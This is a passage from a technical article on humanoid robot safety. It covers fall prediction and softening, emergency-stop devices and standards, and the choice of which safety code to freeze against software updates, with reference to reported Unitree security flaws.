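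Sitting is the best position for a robot that will be left for an hour. But sitting down takes several seconds, and the robot must first put down its load and check that nobody is behind it, because it could injure a toddler by sitting on them. Kneeling needs less room, which may matter in a narrow kitchen. Agility's newer Digit 5 sits down when people come near.

These states work best in sequence. The robot first stands still, then puts down its load, lowers itself to the floor and switches off. This is a full category 1 stop, but the motors, sensors and software must keep working for several more seconds. A reserve battery could supply the power if the main one fails. If the robot draws 500 watts for five seconds, it uses 0.7 watt-hours, far less than a phone battery holds. A reserve battery doesn't help if the balancing software has crashed or a knee motor has broken, so the designer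 still has to plan for a fall.

### Predicting and softening a fall

The longest warning times in recent experiments come from a robot that was only standing. In *Standing Tall*, Prabhakaran, Grizzle and Mungai (2025) ran a fall predictor on a 48 kg version of Digit. The predictor checks the robot's recent motion 40 times a second. In 200 simulated tests, it gave an average warning of 1.17 seconds with no false alarms, and switching to Agility's recovery controller prevented 97 per cent of the falls.

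The hardware trials were fewer and easier, with the team pushing the real robot with a pole about a dozen times. They could not measure false alarms in these trials because the recovery controller took over whenever the predictor expected a fall. In simulation, pushes from the side produced false-alarm rates averaging 13 per cent until the team retrained the predictor on such pushes. The average rate for pushes from all directions then dropped to 0.3 per cent or less. Predicting a fall is harder when the robot is walking, turning or carrying a box.

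In *SafeFall*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) worked with a moving G1. Their predictor gave 0.41 seconds of warning and misjudged 0.06 per cent of stable states as falls. Because it makes 50 judgements a second, the same error rate during ordinary walking would produce about 108 false alarms an hour, each of which could make a stable robot drop to the ground. The real rate is probably much lower, since the test data came from deliberately disturbed walking, where mistakes tend to cluster. The predictor also raised no false alarms in the team's push tests on the real robot.

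Once a fall is unavoidable, a second network takes over and turns the robot so that sturdy parts land first. In simulation, the peak contact force was 1,279 N, compared with 4,036 N for a robot that keeps trying to walk as it falls, a reduction of 68 per cent. But if the robot's joints simply resist movement, the peak is 3,138 N, and the reduction is 59 per cent.

On the real robot, Meng and colleagues measured impulse, which is force multiplied by time. The highest impulse in any tenth of a second fell from 367 to 286 newton-seconds, or 22 per cent. This is consistent with the simulation, because a cushioned fall spreads much the same impulse over a longer time, but nobody has confirmed the 68 per cent figure on hardware. Even the reduced impulse corresponds to an average force of about 2,900 N, more than ten times the limit for a blow to the chest.

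Meng and colleagues designed *SafeFall* to protect the robot rather than bystanders. Their training penalised a blow to the head or hands 2,000 times as heavily as one to the torso, thighs or elbows, so the robot learns to land on its hardest parts. It cannot detect a person underneath because its network receives only joint and balance readings. *SafeFall* works only on flat or nearly flat ground. *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has a similar aim, on the grounds that a single broken part can put a commercial robot out of service.

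Protecting the robot and protecting people sometimes require opposite movements. *Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids* (2026) adds vision so that a robot pushed towards stairs can put out an arm in time to stop its fall. The same reflex could make a robot grab a bystander for support. But a robot also needs vision to fall away from people, so this approach could be adapted to protect them.

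Even a poorly controlled fall is better than going limp. In *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) taught a simulated G1 to fall and get up from five recordings of people doing so. A robot with no motor torque, as in a category 0 stop, had the highest accelerations and joint forces of the methods they compared. They also cut the real robot's torque for half a second, and it recovered its balance. A designer might therefore let a robot try to recover from a brief power interruption instead of triggering a full stop.

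Padding is the only one of these measures that still works when the computer has failed. In *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues covered a 42 kg humanoid with a material that is soft to the touch but stiffens on impact. The padded robot survived more than thirty hard falls, including some after a loss of power, whereas it broke after one or two without the padding.

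The benefit to a person underneath is less certain. When the team pushed the robot over, the highest pressure on the floor fell from 122.8 to 71.6 megapascals. The lower figure is still about 60 times the limit for clamping at the breastbone, though flesh gives way and would spread the load better than a floor. An arm swung into a punching bag is a closer comparison, and there the padding reduced the peak pressure from 19.4 to 8.0 megapascals, which is still nearly seven times the limit.

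### How far away should people stand?

In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot. Brooks co-founded iRobot and later a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots.

He argues that humanoids have stiff bodies and keep their balance with powerful motors that add energy whenever they wobble. If the robot recovers, its legs push that energy into the ground over the next few hundred milliseconds. If it falls, the legs swing freely with that energy and hit whatever is in the way. The simulations by Meng and colleagues support him on this point, since the robot that kept trying to walk hit the ground hardest. Power should therefore go off as soon as the robot is down, because a category 0 stop can no longer make it fall.

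Brooks also warns against assuming that a large robot will be safe because a small one is. Doubling every length multiplies the mass by 2³ = 8, and he estimates that the energy the motors must supply grows by the same factor. That factor is too low for the energy released in a fall, which grows by 2⁴ = 16 because the centre of mass also drops twice as far.

Real robots do not all follow this rule, however. These estimates assume that the centre of mass drops by the same fraction of the robot's height as in the 510-joule example:

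| Robot | Height | Mass | Energy of a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree G1 | 1.30 m | 35 kg | 204 J |
| 1X NEO | 1.68 m | 30 kg | 226 J |
| Earlier Digit | 1.75 m | 65 kg | 510 J |
| Tesla Optimus (2022) | 1.73 m | 73 kg | 566 J |

A G1 scaled up to the NEO's height would weigh about 76 kg. The NEO weighs 30 kg, so its fall energy is close to that of the much shorter G1. Lighter construction is therefore a good answer to the argument about size. It only partly answers the argument about safety, because a fall by the NEO still releases about 140 times the energy that a chest may absorb in the collision example.

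Three metres is a sensible distance for the heavier robots. A robot 1.75 m tall could stumble forward by 68 cm, fall at full length and reach another 50 cm with its arms, which comes to about 2.9 m. Brooks wrote in a reply to a reader that he was much too close to a Digit when it fell a few years ago and has not dared to go near a walking one since.

Someone apparently connected with Agility replied that factories already accept robots in workcells, and that 24 months was a conservative estimate of when a robot could safely leave one. Brooks told the commenter not to expect it that soon. In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, Prather calls stability the top safety concern for humanoids and notes that no current standard fully covers it, although ISO is drafting one, ISO 25785-1.

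Controlled descent answers Brooks less well than lighter construction does, because it depends on the robot having power, working software and enough warning. The experiments so far have also mostly measured damage to the robot. None tested a humanoid falling onto a crash-test dummy, which would be the obvious next step.

Four wheels reduce the risk of a fall further, because the base stays upright when the power goes off. Brooks expects humanoids to exchange their feet for wheels, "at first two", and calls wheeled robots inherently safer than something that can fall on a person just through loss of power. But a robot balancing on two wheels side by side also falls when it loses power. If a 100 kg robot has a four-wheeled base 60 cm wide and a centre of mass 50 cm above the floor, someone would have to push it with about 245 N at a height of 1.2 m to tip it over, nearly five times as much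 as for the legged robot standing like a statue. The designer of a four-wheeled robot can again use a category 0 stop, with brakes that close when the power fails.

With a wheeled base, the designer still has to decide what the arms and their load do when the robot stops. The base can also run over a foot or pin someone against a wall, and at 1.4 metres per second the 100 kg robot carries 98 joules of kinetic energy. Hard braking can tip it over if the designer puts the heavy parts too high.

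The main drawback of a wheeled robot is that it cannot climb stairs. This hardly matters in a factory with a flat floor, where the owner could often remove the steps, kerbs and narrow gaps that legs would help with. It matters more in a two-storey house, but a wheeled robot could still load the dishwasher on the ground floor, and the family could buy a second one for upstairs.

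## Choosing who can trigger a stop, and by what route

A stopping sequence works only if the command to stop reaches the robot. The command may travel along a few centimetres of wire, or from a phone through the maker's servers to the robot, a longer route with more places to fail.

### What makes a stop an emergency stop

ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), contains the main requirements for emergency stops. A single human action must trigger the stop, which must be available at all times and override everything else the machine is doing. The stop must then latch, meaning it stays in force until someone deliberately releases the device that triggered it. Releasing the device must not set the machine moving again without a separate start command.

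The emergency stop must not hinder the release of trapped people, and people must be able to use it without first weighing the consequences. The second requirement is hard to meet in a humanoid. If pressing the button could make the robot drop an old man it is helping out of his chair, his carer has to hesitate. The designer therefore has to work out beforehand what the robot should do if someone stops it at any such moment.

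ISO also forbids using an emergency stop as a substitute for other protection. An arm can reach the force limit on a trapped hand within milliseconds, before anyone can press a button. The button helps when harm is ongoing or has not yet happened, such as when a hand stays clamped or a robot is walking towards the stairs.

The design of an emergency stop button is meant to save time. According to IDEC's *ISO13850*, a switch maker's guide to the standard, the button must be red, on a yellow background where practicable, and should carry no text, because people hesitate over words they cannot read. It should be between 0.6 and 1.7 metres above the floor. The whole system behind the button must reach at least performance level c, which allows one to three dangerous failures per million hours. ANSI Blog also lists wires, ropes, bars, handles and foot pedals as emergency stop devices.

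It is less clear whether a household robot must have such a device. IFA, the German accident insurers' research institute, notes that the EU's Machinery Directive requires emergency stops on all machines. But the Machinery Regulation, which replaces the directive in early 2027, excludes household appliances for domestic use if they fall under certain other EU directives. A maker could argue that this exclusion covers a humanoid that loads the dishwasher.

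### A button on the body

The shortest route starts at a button on the robot. In a typical safety circuit, current flows as long as the robot is allowed to move, and pressing the button interrupts it. A broken wire, the most common fault, also interrupts the current, so it stops the robot just as a press would. The button pushes its contacts apart mechanically, so they open even if they are stuck together.

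On a welding arm, the open contacts can cut the power directly. On a walking robot, they should signal the safety controller, which starts a controlled stop and a timer. If the robot is still moving when the time runs out, the controller cuts the power and the robot falls. A fall is bad, but probably better than leaving the robot running after it has failed to stop on command. In Digit, the emergency-stop signal travels over the robot's internal data network using a special safety protocol, according to heise.

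The main weakness of an emergency stop button is that a person has to reach it. IDEC quotes a requirement that the operator "and others who could need to" use the device can reach it without danger. That is hard to achieve on a humanoid. UBTECH's *Walker S2 Product Manual* tells people to stay at least 1.5 metres from the moving robot, but the emergency stop is on the robot's back. Someone the robot has gripped from the front would have to reach around it to press the button.

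Pressing the Walker S2's button locks all its motors, in what UBTECH calls the "wooden man state". The manual uses nearly the same name for a locked mode selected from the remote control, in which the robot can stand "but will fall over with a touch". If the two are the same, a hard push on the button might knock over the 70 kg robot. Locked motors could also hold a clamped hand shut, so the designer would need a way to open the fingers after a stop.

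A fall can also put the button out of reach. In 2023, Optimus had its red button on the back of its neck. A robot that falls backwards, as one did in Miami, lands on that side. A three-year-old could hardly reach the neck even when the robot is standing.

Makers of wheeled warehouse robots often fit stop buttons at opposite ends of the machine. NKK Switches, which sells such buttons, advises changing any layout that makes someone step into the robot's path to reach one. A humanoid could have one button on the chest and another between the shoulder blades. But more buttons mean more accidental presses in narrow doorways, and each accidental press makes the owner more likely to tape over the buttons. In a home, it would make sense to add a button on the kitchen wall, which needs a radio link to the robot but keeps the person out of its reach.

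### Pendants and the lost link

A handheld pendant with a cable works like the button on the body, and a torn cable stops the robot. The cable is practical in a laboratory, but in a house a person or the robot could trip over it.

A wireless pendant can send a stop signal, but the signal may not get through if the battery is flat or a wall is in the way. The pendant therefore also keeps sending messages to confirm that it is still connected. The robot stops if it receives a stop signal or if those messages cease. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft revision of the standard for wireless controls, calls the first an active stop and the second a passive stop.

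The Dutch industry guide *Cableless control of machinery* (Bastiaans, van Leeuwen and Nagtegaal, 2024) gives half a second as the longest a machine should wait before treating a lost signal as a command to stop. A robot walking at one metre per second travels half a metre in that time before it begins to stop. A much shorter wait causes false alarms. Suppose the pendant sends 20 messages a second and one in a hundred gets lost at random. If the robot stops after two missing messages in a row, it will stop needlessly about seven times an hour. If it waits for ten, random losses will almost never stop it.

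Half a second is therefore a reasonable compromise, as long as the stop doesn't make the robot fall. An early Digit fell when it lost its connection. To avoid such falls, Bastiaans and colleagues allow a controlled stop after a lost connection. When the connection returns, the robot must stay where it is until someone deliberately restarts it.

Whether a robot should stop when it loses a link depends on whether someone is relying on that link to stop it. A household robot that works on its own and has stop buttons on its body should keep working when its owner goes shopping with their phone, because nobody depends on the phone to stop it. But if a carer is relying on a pendant, the robot has to stop when it loses the pendant's signal. The designer has to decide which devices the robot must stay connected to in each mode.

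An inactive stop button may be worse than no button, since someone will lose time pressing it in an emergency. ISO therefore requires at least one permanently available stop device on the machine if the others are wireless or detachable. The maker must also prevent people from confusing active and inactive buttons, for example by using a button that lights up only while it is connected, covering the inactive button, or providing a place to store the pendant.

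Remote stops also have limited range. Unitree's *Go1 User Manual* (2021) tells owners of the robot dog to use its separate stop remote within 10 metres, with no obstacles or electromagnetic interference, because otherwise it may not work. Few homes meet those conditions. FORT Robotics (2026) sells a safety-certified wireless stop that a worker can wear. A similar device, worn like an old person's alarm pendant, would suit someone who cannot outrun a humanoid or reach its neck.

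### Why a phone does not qualify

Musk promised in 2023 that owners would be able to stop Optimus from their phones, but a phone on its own cannot be an emergency stop device under the current standards. Control Design's *What are the different acceptable types of e-stop devices?* explains that a touchscreen has no contact that a finger can force open, and that it stops working if it loses power or someone reprograms it. Bastiaans and colleagues accept an ordinary phone for a normal controlled stop but require extra hardware and signal checks for an emergency stop.

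Such hardware exists for tablets. DGUV built a demonstration model that adds an emergency stop to a tablet, along with an enabling switch that the operator must hold for the machine to start. IDEC now sells a device with a hard-wired stop button for tablets, according to Drives & Controls' *Device adds safety functions to tablet-based HMIs* (2026). But a phone in a frame with a stop button is effectively a pendant, and few people will carry one around the house.

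An ordinary phone is also slow to use. Finding it, unlocking it, opening the app and pressing "stop" might take eight seconds, and a robot walking at one metre per second would travel eight metres in that time. The app is better suited to an owner who hears an odd noise from the next room than to someone whose sleeve is caught in the robot's hand.

### What "local" has to mean

A stop button in a phone app may signal the robot directly by Bluetooth, or it may send a message over the internet to the maker's servers, which pass it on. The owner sees no difference until the internet connection fails. A stop is local only if it works without the internet, the maker's servers or the AI that plans the robot's actions.

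The main argument against sending a stop command over the internet and through a server is that each link adds its own failures. A server that works 99.9 per cent of the time is still down for nearly nine hours a year, and a home internet connection may well be less reliable. Whoever runs the server can also delay or block the command, which conflicts with Musk's promise that Tesla would have no override.

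Sending the stop command through the planning AI is also risky. People usually press "stop" because the robot is doing something wrong, and the planning software is a likely cause. The same fault can then block the command. If the software has crashed, it can't receive the command. A neural network that is still running may treat "stop" as one more input alongside the instruction to clear the table, and nobody can test its response in every situation. Developers would also have to retest the stop after each update to the network.

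The stop command should therefore go to the safety controller first. The controller stops the robot and then signals the planner to stop issuing movements for the ended task. On a legged robot, stopping also depends on the balancing software, which has no safety rating of its own in robots such as the Unitree G1. A designer can at least keep that software separate from the planner and change it rarely.

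The stop command on Unitree's G1 still works in debug mode, which halts the robot's normal motion-control program, so the command apparently does not depend on that program. Whether it also works when the whole computer has frozen is undocumented.

An assessor can check these conditions in an afternoon. With the robot on a safety rope, the assessor unplugs the router, blocks the maker's servers and freezes the planning software, trying every stop after each step. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, recommends withdrawing a robot's permission to act at random points in a task and recording how quickly the change reaches the motors. The same method would show whether a stop works only when the robot is idle.

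### A spoken stop

Shouting is the most natural way to stop a robot, and it works when both hands are full or trapped. In 2022 Musk gave the example of someone saying "stop stop stop", according to Teslarati. A microphone has to pick up the sound, a program has to recognise the word, and the result has to reach the safety controller. All of this can happen inside the robot, because a small chip can recognise a single word without the internet, much as a phone detects its wake word. If the robot instead sends the sound to a large language model on a server, the stop relies on equipment outside the robot, as it does with the phone app.

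The main weakness of a shouted stop command is that the program may not recognise it. If the program recognised 95 per cent of shouts and its mistakes were independent, it would miss three shouts in a row only once in 8,000 times. But a loud extractor fan, a strong accent or a small child's voice affects all three shouts, so repeating the word helps much less than that. Someone with a hand over their mouth cannot shout, and some people cannot speak.

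False stops also matter. If the program wrongly detects "stop" once in every ten hours of speech, a household with four hours of conversation and television a day will have about three false stops a week. Making the program stricter reduces these but makes it miss more real shouts.

A voice command cannot be an emergency stop in the formal sense, because ISO defines the device as "manually actuated". A shout also cannot latch as a button does, although the safety controller could maintain the stop until someone resets the robot by hand. Even if the definition changes, the requirement for performance level c would remain, and a recogniser that misses one shout in twenty seems very far from meeting it. A voice command is still worth adding, because a robot that responds to most shouts and also has a red button is safer than one with only the button, as long as nobody leaves out the button because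 the voice command exists.

### The remote operator

Sometimes the person who could stop the robot is in another building. 1X offers a scheduled service in which someone from the company, called an Expert, remotely supervises the NEO during chores it has not learned. The operator sees the room only through the robot's cameras, which may never show a child behind it. If the picture takes 0.2 seconds to arrive, the operator takes 0.5 seconds to react and the command takes 0.1 seconds to return, a hand moving at one metre per second travels 80 cm before the command arrives.

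A remote operator is a poor substitute for a stop control in the room. A person in the room must be able to overrule the operator, and only someone in the room should be able to reset the stop, because the operator cannot see whether a finger is still caught.

A remotely controlled robot has to stop itself if the connection fails or the operator leaves, because nobody is then controlling it. The Optimus that fell in Miami had first raised both hands towards its head, according to Fortune, which also reported doubts about how autonomous the robot was. The gesture resembles taking off a headset. Tesla has not confirmed that an operator did this, but designers should plan for it anyway. A hold-to-run switch, which the operator must keep pressed, would bring the robot to a controlled stop when released, instead of letting it copy the operator's last movements.

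### Who may stop the robot?

Musk wanted anyone to be able to stop Optimus, which seems right for a button on the robot's body. The person in danger may be a visitor, a plumber or a child, and none of them will have a password. If only the owner can stop the robot, no one can stop it when the owner is out.

The objection to letting anyone stop the robot is that it invites pranks. In a shop, teenagers will press the button to see what happens, and a robot that stops ten times a day is of little use. A stop can also come at a bad moment, such as while the robot is carrying a pan of hot oil. UBTECH forbids users to press the Walker S2's button "casually", and Rainbow Robotics, a Korean maker, tells owners of its robot dog to use the app's emergency button only in critical situations, because the button cuts power to all the motors. Both warnings are accurate about what these machines do, but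 they also make a frightened person hesitate, which ISO's rule about consequences is supposed to prevent.

Much of this can be solved by letting anyone stop the robot but allowing only the owner or a trained person to restart it, after checking why it stopped. Pranks then waste time but hurt nobody, provided the stop itself is safe. If an emergency stop makes the robot collapse, giving everyone access to it is unsafe, so how many people can have access depends partly on how safely the robot stops.

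Distance can also usefully limit who is able to stop a robot. Someone who presses a button on the robot has to stand next to it, can usually see what it is holding, and stops only that robot. A shout from across the room can stop several. A command over the internet could stop every robot of that model at once, including one that is helping someone down the stairs. The IEC requires a key, an access code or something similar to prevent unauthorised use of wireless controls. The phone app needs the same protection, partly because wireless links can have security flaws.

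A milder response may be enough for the spoken command. The robot could stop moving, keep its balance and its grip on any load, and wait for someone to confirm or cancel, while the red button triggers the full latched stop. If the television then sets off a false "stop", the owner loses a few seconds.

### Where current robots put their stops

Among the robots compared here, Agility's has the best-documented stop arrangement, though that arrangement was built for factories. Tech Briefs quotes Melonee Wise, then Agility's chief product officer, as saying of the humanoid industry that "we don't even have the basic" red button that stops a robot.

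| Robot | Stop on the body | Handheld stop | Phone or voice stop | If the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit (2025) | Emergency-stop button | Wireless pendant with emergency stop | Undocumented | Controlled stop |
| Unitree G1 | Battery switch only | Two buttons on the remote | Undocumented | Undocumented |
| 1X NEO | Undocumented | Undocumented | Voice and app control; stop undocumented | Undocumented |
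| Tesla Optimus | Red button on neck (2023); effect undocumented | Promised | Both promised | Undocumented |

The G1's stop is the most awkward of those its maker has documented. According to the *Unitree G1 User Manual* by MYBOTSHOP, the robot's German distributor, the user holds L2 and presses B, and the robot sinks slowly to the ground as its motors resist the movement. Older firmware used L1 and A. A trained user can learn the combination, but a bystander who picks up the remote can't guess it, and a user who learned the old one may press the wrong buttons in a panic. The switch on the battery is no better, because the user has to hold it down for more than two seconds while right beside the moving robot.

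Stopping Unitree's smaller R1 takes even longer. MYBOTSHOP's *Unitree R1 User Manual* tells users to hold L2 and B for more than five seconds. The long hold prevents accidental stops, but a robot walking at one metre per second travels five metres before the command takes effect. Other makers use a dedicated button. AgiBot's *User Manual X2* places the emergency stop on the remote control, and Rainbow Robotics' *E‑Stop Basics* describes a button and a remote stop that both cut the power.

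Despite the gaps for the NEO and Optimus, both robots may have a stop. Tesla Oracle called the red button on Optimus an on/off and pause switch, but pausing and switching off are very different for a robot on two legs. For the NEO, 1X advertises voice control of "all features", which might include stopping. Because 1X sells the robot to families, the first page of its description should show where the off-switch is, next to the price.

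## Deciding which safety software must never change

An assessor tests a robot's stop button, speed limit and force limit with one version of its software, but the maker may release another version a week later. A designer can freeze part of the safety software so that remote updates can't change it. In 2022, Musk proposed a safeguard of this kind, a ROM chip in every Optimus. Choosing what to freeze is hard because remote updates can't fix mistakes in frozen code either.

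### Why a designer would freeze code

In the earlier example of a 10,000-robot fleet, random faults disable a safety function on about one robot every four days. A bad update can disable the same function on every robot overnight.

A software update might contain a mistake, such as a speed limit that an engineer raised for a test and forgot to lower. It might come from an intruder who has taken over the maker's servers. Or the maker might relax a limit, perhaps because customers complain that the robot is slow. 1X advertises hands that can move at 8 metres per second. If software held them to 2 metres per second, changing that one number to 8 would allow them 16 times the kinetic energy.

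Owners can't take the maker's good behaviour for granted. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reported that Unitree had installed an apparent backdoor on its Go1 robot dogs before selling them. According to the two security researchers who found it, anyone could use it to spy on customers around the world. The case involved surveillance rather than force limits, but a company that can install a backdoor can also remove a speed limit. Passwords and encryption don't prevent this, because the maker controls them.

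### What freezing costs

Suppose a frozen speed limiter counts milliseconds in a 32-bit number. After 2³² milliseconds, or 49.7 days, the counter returns to zero, and a careless comparison of two times could then switch the limiter off until someone restarts the robot. Testers could easily miss this, because few run a robot for 50 days without a break. If the code were updatable, the maker could send out a correction the day after someone found the mistake, instead of having to replace a part in every robot or rely on every owner to restart the machine once a month.

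If a service visit and a new part cost $300 per robot, fixing a flaw in 10,000 robots would cost $3 million. Musk has talked about making 20,000 robots a week, and fixing a year's output at that rate would cost about $312 million. A maker facing that bill has a strong reason to decide that the flaw isn't serious.

Safety code that must never change should be short enough to test completely. A stop function with eight on/off inputs has 256 input combinations, and a tester can try them all, though the order in which the inputs change adds more cases. A neural network that takes in camera images has too many possible inputs to test this way.

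### Five ways to fix a function in place

A designer has more choice than frozen or not frozen. The table runs from the most fixed option to the least.

| Option | Who can change it | How the maker repairs a flaw | What it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wired logic, no software | Someone who rewires the robot | New circuit board | Stop button, current limit, watchdog timer |
| Mask ROM | Nobody, once the chip exists | New chip, made to a new pattern | Short start-up code in very large numbers of robots |
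| One-time programmable memory | The maker, once | New chip | Limits that differ between models |
| Memory writable only with physical access | A technician, or anyone who opens the cover | Service visit | The safety controller's program |
| Signed updates with rollback protection | Whoever holds the signing key | Remote update | Balance, detection of people, task planning |

Wired logic can limit a motor's current as well as connect a button to a switch. The designer puts a small resistor in the motor's supply, which produces a voltage proportional to the current. A comparator, a circuit that compares two voltages, switches the motor drive off when that voltage exceeds a fixed reference. It reacts much faster than a fuse, and the designer can choose how long a peak it tolerates. The circuit has no program to attack, but it can't take the robot's task into account.

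Mask ROM stores a program in the chip's physical pattern, which the factory prints identically on every copy using a set of masks. Correcting the program requires new masks and usually months of waiting, so mask ROM makes sense only for code that a maker will put in huge numbers of chips and expects never to change.

One-time programmable memory leaves the factory blank. In a common design, it contains fuses, and the robot maker stores a program or a number by blowing some of them. This lets the maker use the same chip in a household robot with a low current limit and a factory robot with a higher one. Someone who gained control of the chip could still blow the remaining fuses, so the maker has to lock the memory after writing to it.

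The next option is ordinary rewritable memory with a switch in its write line, under a screwed-down cover. While the switch is open, no computer in the robot can change the contents. The switch has to be physical, because an intruder can change a software setting. Correcting the software is possible but slow, because a technician has to visit each robot. If each technician can visit six robots a day, 20 technicians need 83 working days, about four months, to correct 10,000 robots. Anyone else with a screwdriver can also reach the switch, including an owner who wants a faster robot.

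Signed updates are the most flexible. The maker uses a secret key to compute a signature for each new version of the software, and the robot checks the signature with a matching public key that cannot produce signatures. If an intruder alters the update on the way, the check fails. An old version with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so to prevent rollback the robot also keeps a counter that can only go up and refuses any version with a lower number. If the counter consists of 64 one-time fuses, the maker can retire one version a month for just over five years.

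Checking software signatures requires some code that can't be changed. The program that checks them belongs in ROM, because the signatures would be worthless if an intruder could replace it.

A signature also shows only who issued an update, so a robot would accept a faulty update if its maker had signed it. To catch mistakes, the maker can send each update to a hundred robots and wait a week before releasing it to the rest. To guard against the maker itself, the robot could require a second signature from an independent test laboratory before accepting any change to its safety functions. That would delay urgent corrections, but probably by days, whereas replacing a part takes months.

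### Dividing the code in a humanoid

Here is one reasonable allocation for a two-legged household robot:

| Function | Where it runs | How fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Stop button and final power cut | Its own circuit | Wired logic |
| Highest current for each motor | Motor drive | Wired logic |
| Watchdog and deadline for stopping | Separate timer | One-time programmable memory |
| Checking of signatures at start-up | Each computer that takes signed updates | Mask ROM |
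| Speed limits and the steps of a stop | Safety controller | Memory writable only with physical access |
| Balance control | Motion computer | Signed updates |
| Detection of people, task planning, speech | Main computer | Signed updates |

The limit on motor current works best as a fixed maximum with a lower, adjustable limit beneath it. In an earlier example, a shoulder needed 59 newton-metres of torque to hold an 8 kg shopping bag. Suppose the motor and gears deliver 2 newton-metres per ampere. A wired limit of 35 amperes then allows 70 newton-metres, 11 more than the bag requires. Under that limit, the arm can press down with at most 136 N at the hand and 273 N at the elbow when the hand is empty.

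The safety controller could lower the current limit to 15 amperes whenever the hand is empty. That reduces the force at the elbow to 139 N, just under the 140 N limit for a trapped hand. But the controller probably gets that information from the main computer, whose software changes. If a bad update makes the computer report a shopping bag when the hand is empty, the force at the elbow doubles. It can't go any higher, because the drive always applies the lower of the two limits. The ceiling doesn't limit the arm's speed, so the safety controller also needs its own speed limits.

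A watchdog timer is a countdown that a computer has to reset regularly, for example every 20 milliseconds. If the computer freezes, the countdown reaches zero and triggers a stop. The timer does not detect a program that is still running but malfunctioning.

The designer has to choose a deadline carefully before freezing the timer that cuts the power if a controlled stop takes too long. The Unitree G1 needed up to about 1.3 seconds to stand still in the Siemens tests, so two seconds would be a sensible deadline for that step, and perhaps eight for sitting down and switching off. But if the robot takes nine seconds to sit down with a heavy load under a later version of the balance software, the timer will cut the power just before the robot reaches the floor. A much longer deadline avoids this but gives a malfunctioning robot more time to hurt someone.

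The software that controls balance and detects people has to stay updatable. A new hand or a heavier battery changes how the robot balances, joints wear, and makers keep discovering situations in which their robots fall. Agility Robotics intends to monitor the AI in its working robots for poor performance, conditions that nobody foresaw during development, and "model drift", a gradual loss of accuracy. Correcting such problems would require updates.

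A chip that nobody can update can guarantee that a walking robot's motors lose power, but not that the robot stays upright. The frozen button can start a controlled stop, but the balance software has to finish it, and the maker may have recently replaced that software. If the new version handles the stop command badly, the frozen timer cuts the power and the robot falls.

One way to narrow this gap is to add a relay that closes when the power fails and short-circuits the motor windings, which makes each motor resist being turned. Without any software, the robot then sinks instead of going limp. Judging by the SafeFall simulations, this would soften the fall only modestly.

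The robot could also keep walking disabled after an update until someone presses the stop button and the frozen timer confirms that the robot came to rest in time. This test would take the owner a minute and would also check the button. The owner would need to keep the robot well away from people and stairs during the test. If the robot fails, it could restore a saved copy of the previous balance software. Rollback protection normally blocks this, but an exception seems reasonable if the motion computer has no internet connection, since old security flaws matter less where outsiders can't reach them.

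The safety controller must also be separate from the main computer. The main computer may send it requests to move, which it can approve or refuse, but must be unable to write to its memory. A single chip that handles vision, communications and safety would give much weaker protection, even if it included some ROM.

### The flaws in Unitree's robots

A security flaw in Unitree's robots shows why the separation matters. Researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed it in September 2025, and it affected the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), an outsider within wireless range could take complete control of a robot, which could then infect others nearby. The researchers' demonstration only restarted the robot, but a restart would probably make a walking humanoid fall.

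The researchers had contacted Unitree in May 2025, and the company stopped replying in July. Nine days after the disclosure, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon. An update could repair the flaw, but Makris warned that an intruder could secretly block a robot's firmware updates. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the robot security company Alias Robotics, advised owners in the meantime to connect their robots only to isolated networks and switch off Bluetooth.

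Two later findings concerned Unitree's own systems. In *Skynet Starter Kit*, a talk at a hacker conference in December 2025, Qu, Xu and Xiao reported that a flaw in Unitree's cloud service had let them take over any G1 connected to the internet. Frozen limits are meant to contain this fleet-wide risk. In February 2026, NIST's *CVE-2026-1442*, an entry in the US government's database of security flaws, warned that an unauthorised person could alter Unitree's firmware updates and that the robots might then accept them as genuine. The flaw appeared to affect all of Unitree's current products. Weakly protected updates can be worse than no updates, because they give an intruder a way to change the software permanently.

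The flaws disclosed on 27 August 2026 affected the G1 EDU, the version for research and teaching. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reported that an outsider nearby or on an adjacent network could take full control, with one flaw giving control of the computer responsible for walking. In July, Unitree had closed a related gap in its cloud service that had exposed robots to people other than their owners. Neither The Hacker News nor SC Media's *Two root remote code execution flaws found in Unitree G1 EDU robot* (2026) could confirm a firmware version that fixed the G1 EDU flaws. Both flaws are in software, so new firmware should be able to fix them.

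An intruder who takes over the computer that controls the G1's walking could presumably also block a controlled stop. A bystander might then have to rely on the robot's slow battery switch.

These cases support both sides of the argument about freezing software. The flaws were in communication software, which is too complex to get right the first time, so a maker that froze it would have had to replace parts in every robot to fix them. But the intruder could change anything that the captured computer could change, so only limits that the computer could not change, such as a wired current limit, would still have protected people. Unitree's months of silence also show that updatable software helps only if the maker sends the updates.

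Unitree may be no worse than its competitors. Mayoral-Vilches said researchers concentrate on its robots because they are affordable and easy to get. Academic work has not filled the gap either, since Sárosi found that most studies in his review dealt with physical safety and fewer with cybersecurity.

### What the Machinery Regulation requires

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027. A maker must identify the software on which a machine's safety depends and protect it adequately against accidental or deliberate corruption. The machine must be able to show at any time which version it is running, and must collect evidence of any change, authorised or not. A log of later uploads of safety software must cover five years. The control system must withstand foreseeable attacks by outsiders, and once someone gives a stop command,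 nothing may prevent the machine from stopping.

Code that cannot be changed makes most of these duties easier. A chip that nobody can rewrite is well protected against corruption, and there are no later uploads to log. The robot must still be able to report which version the chip contains.

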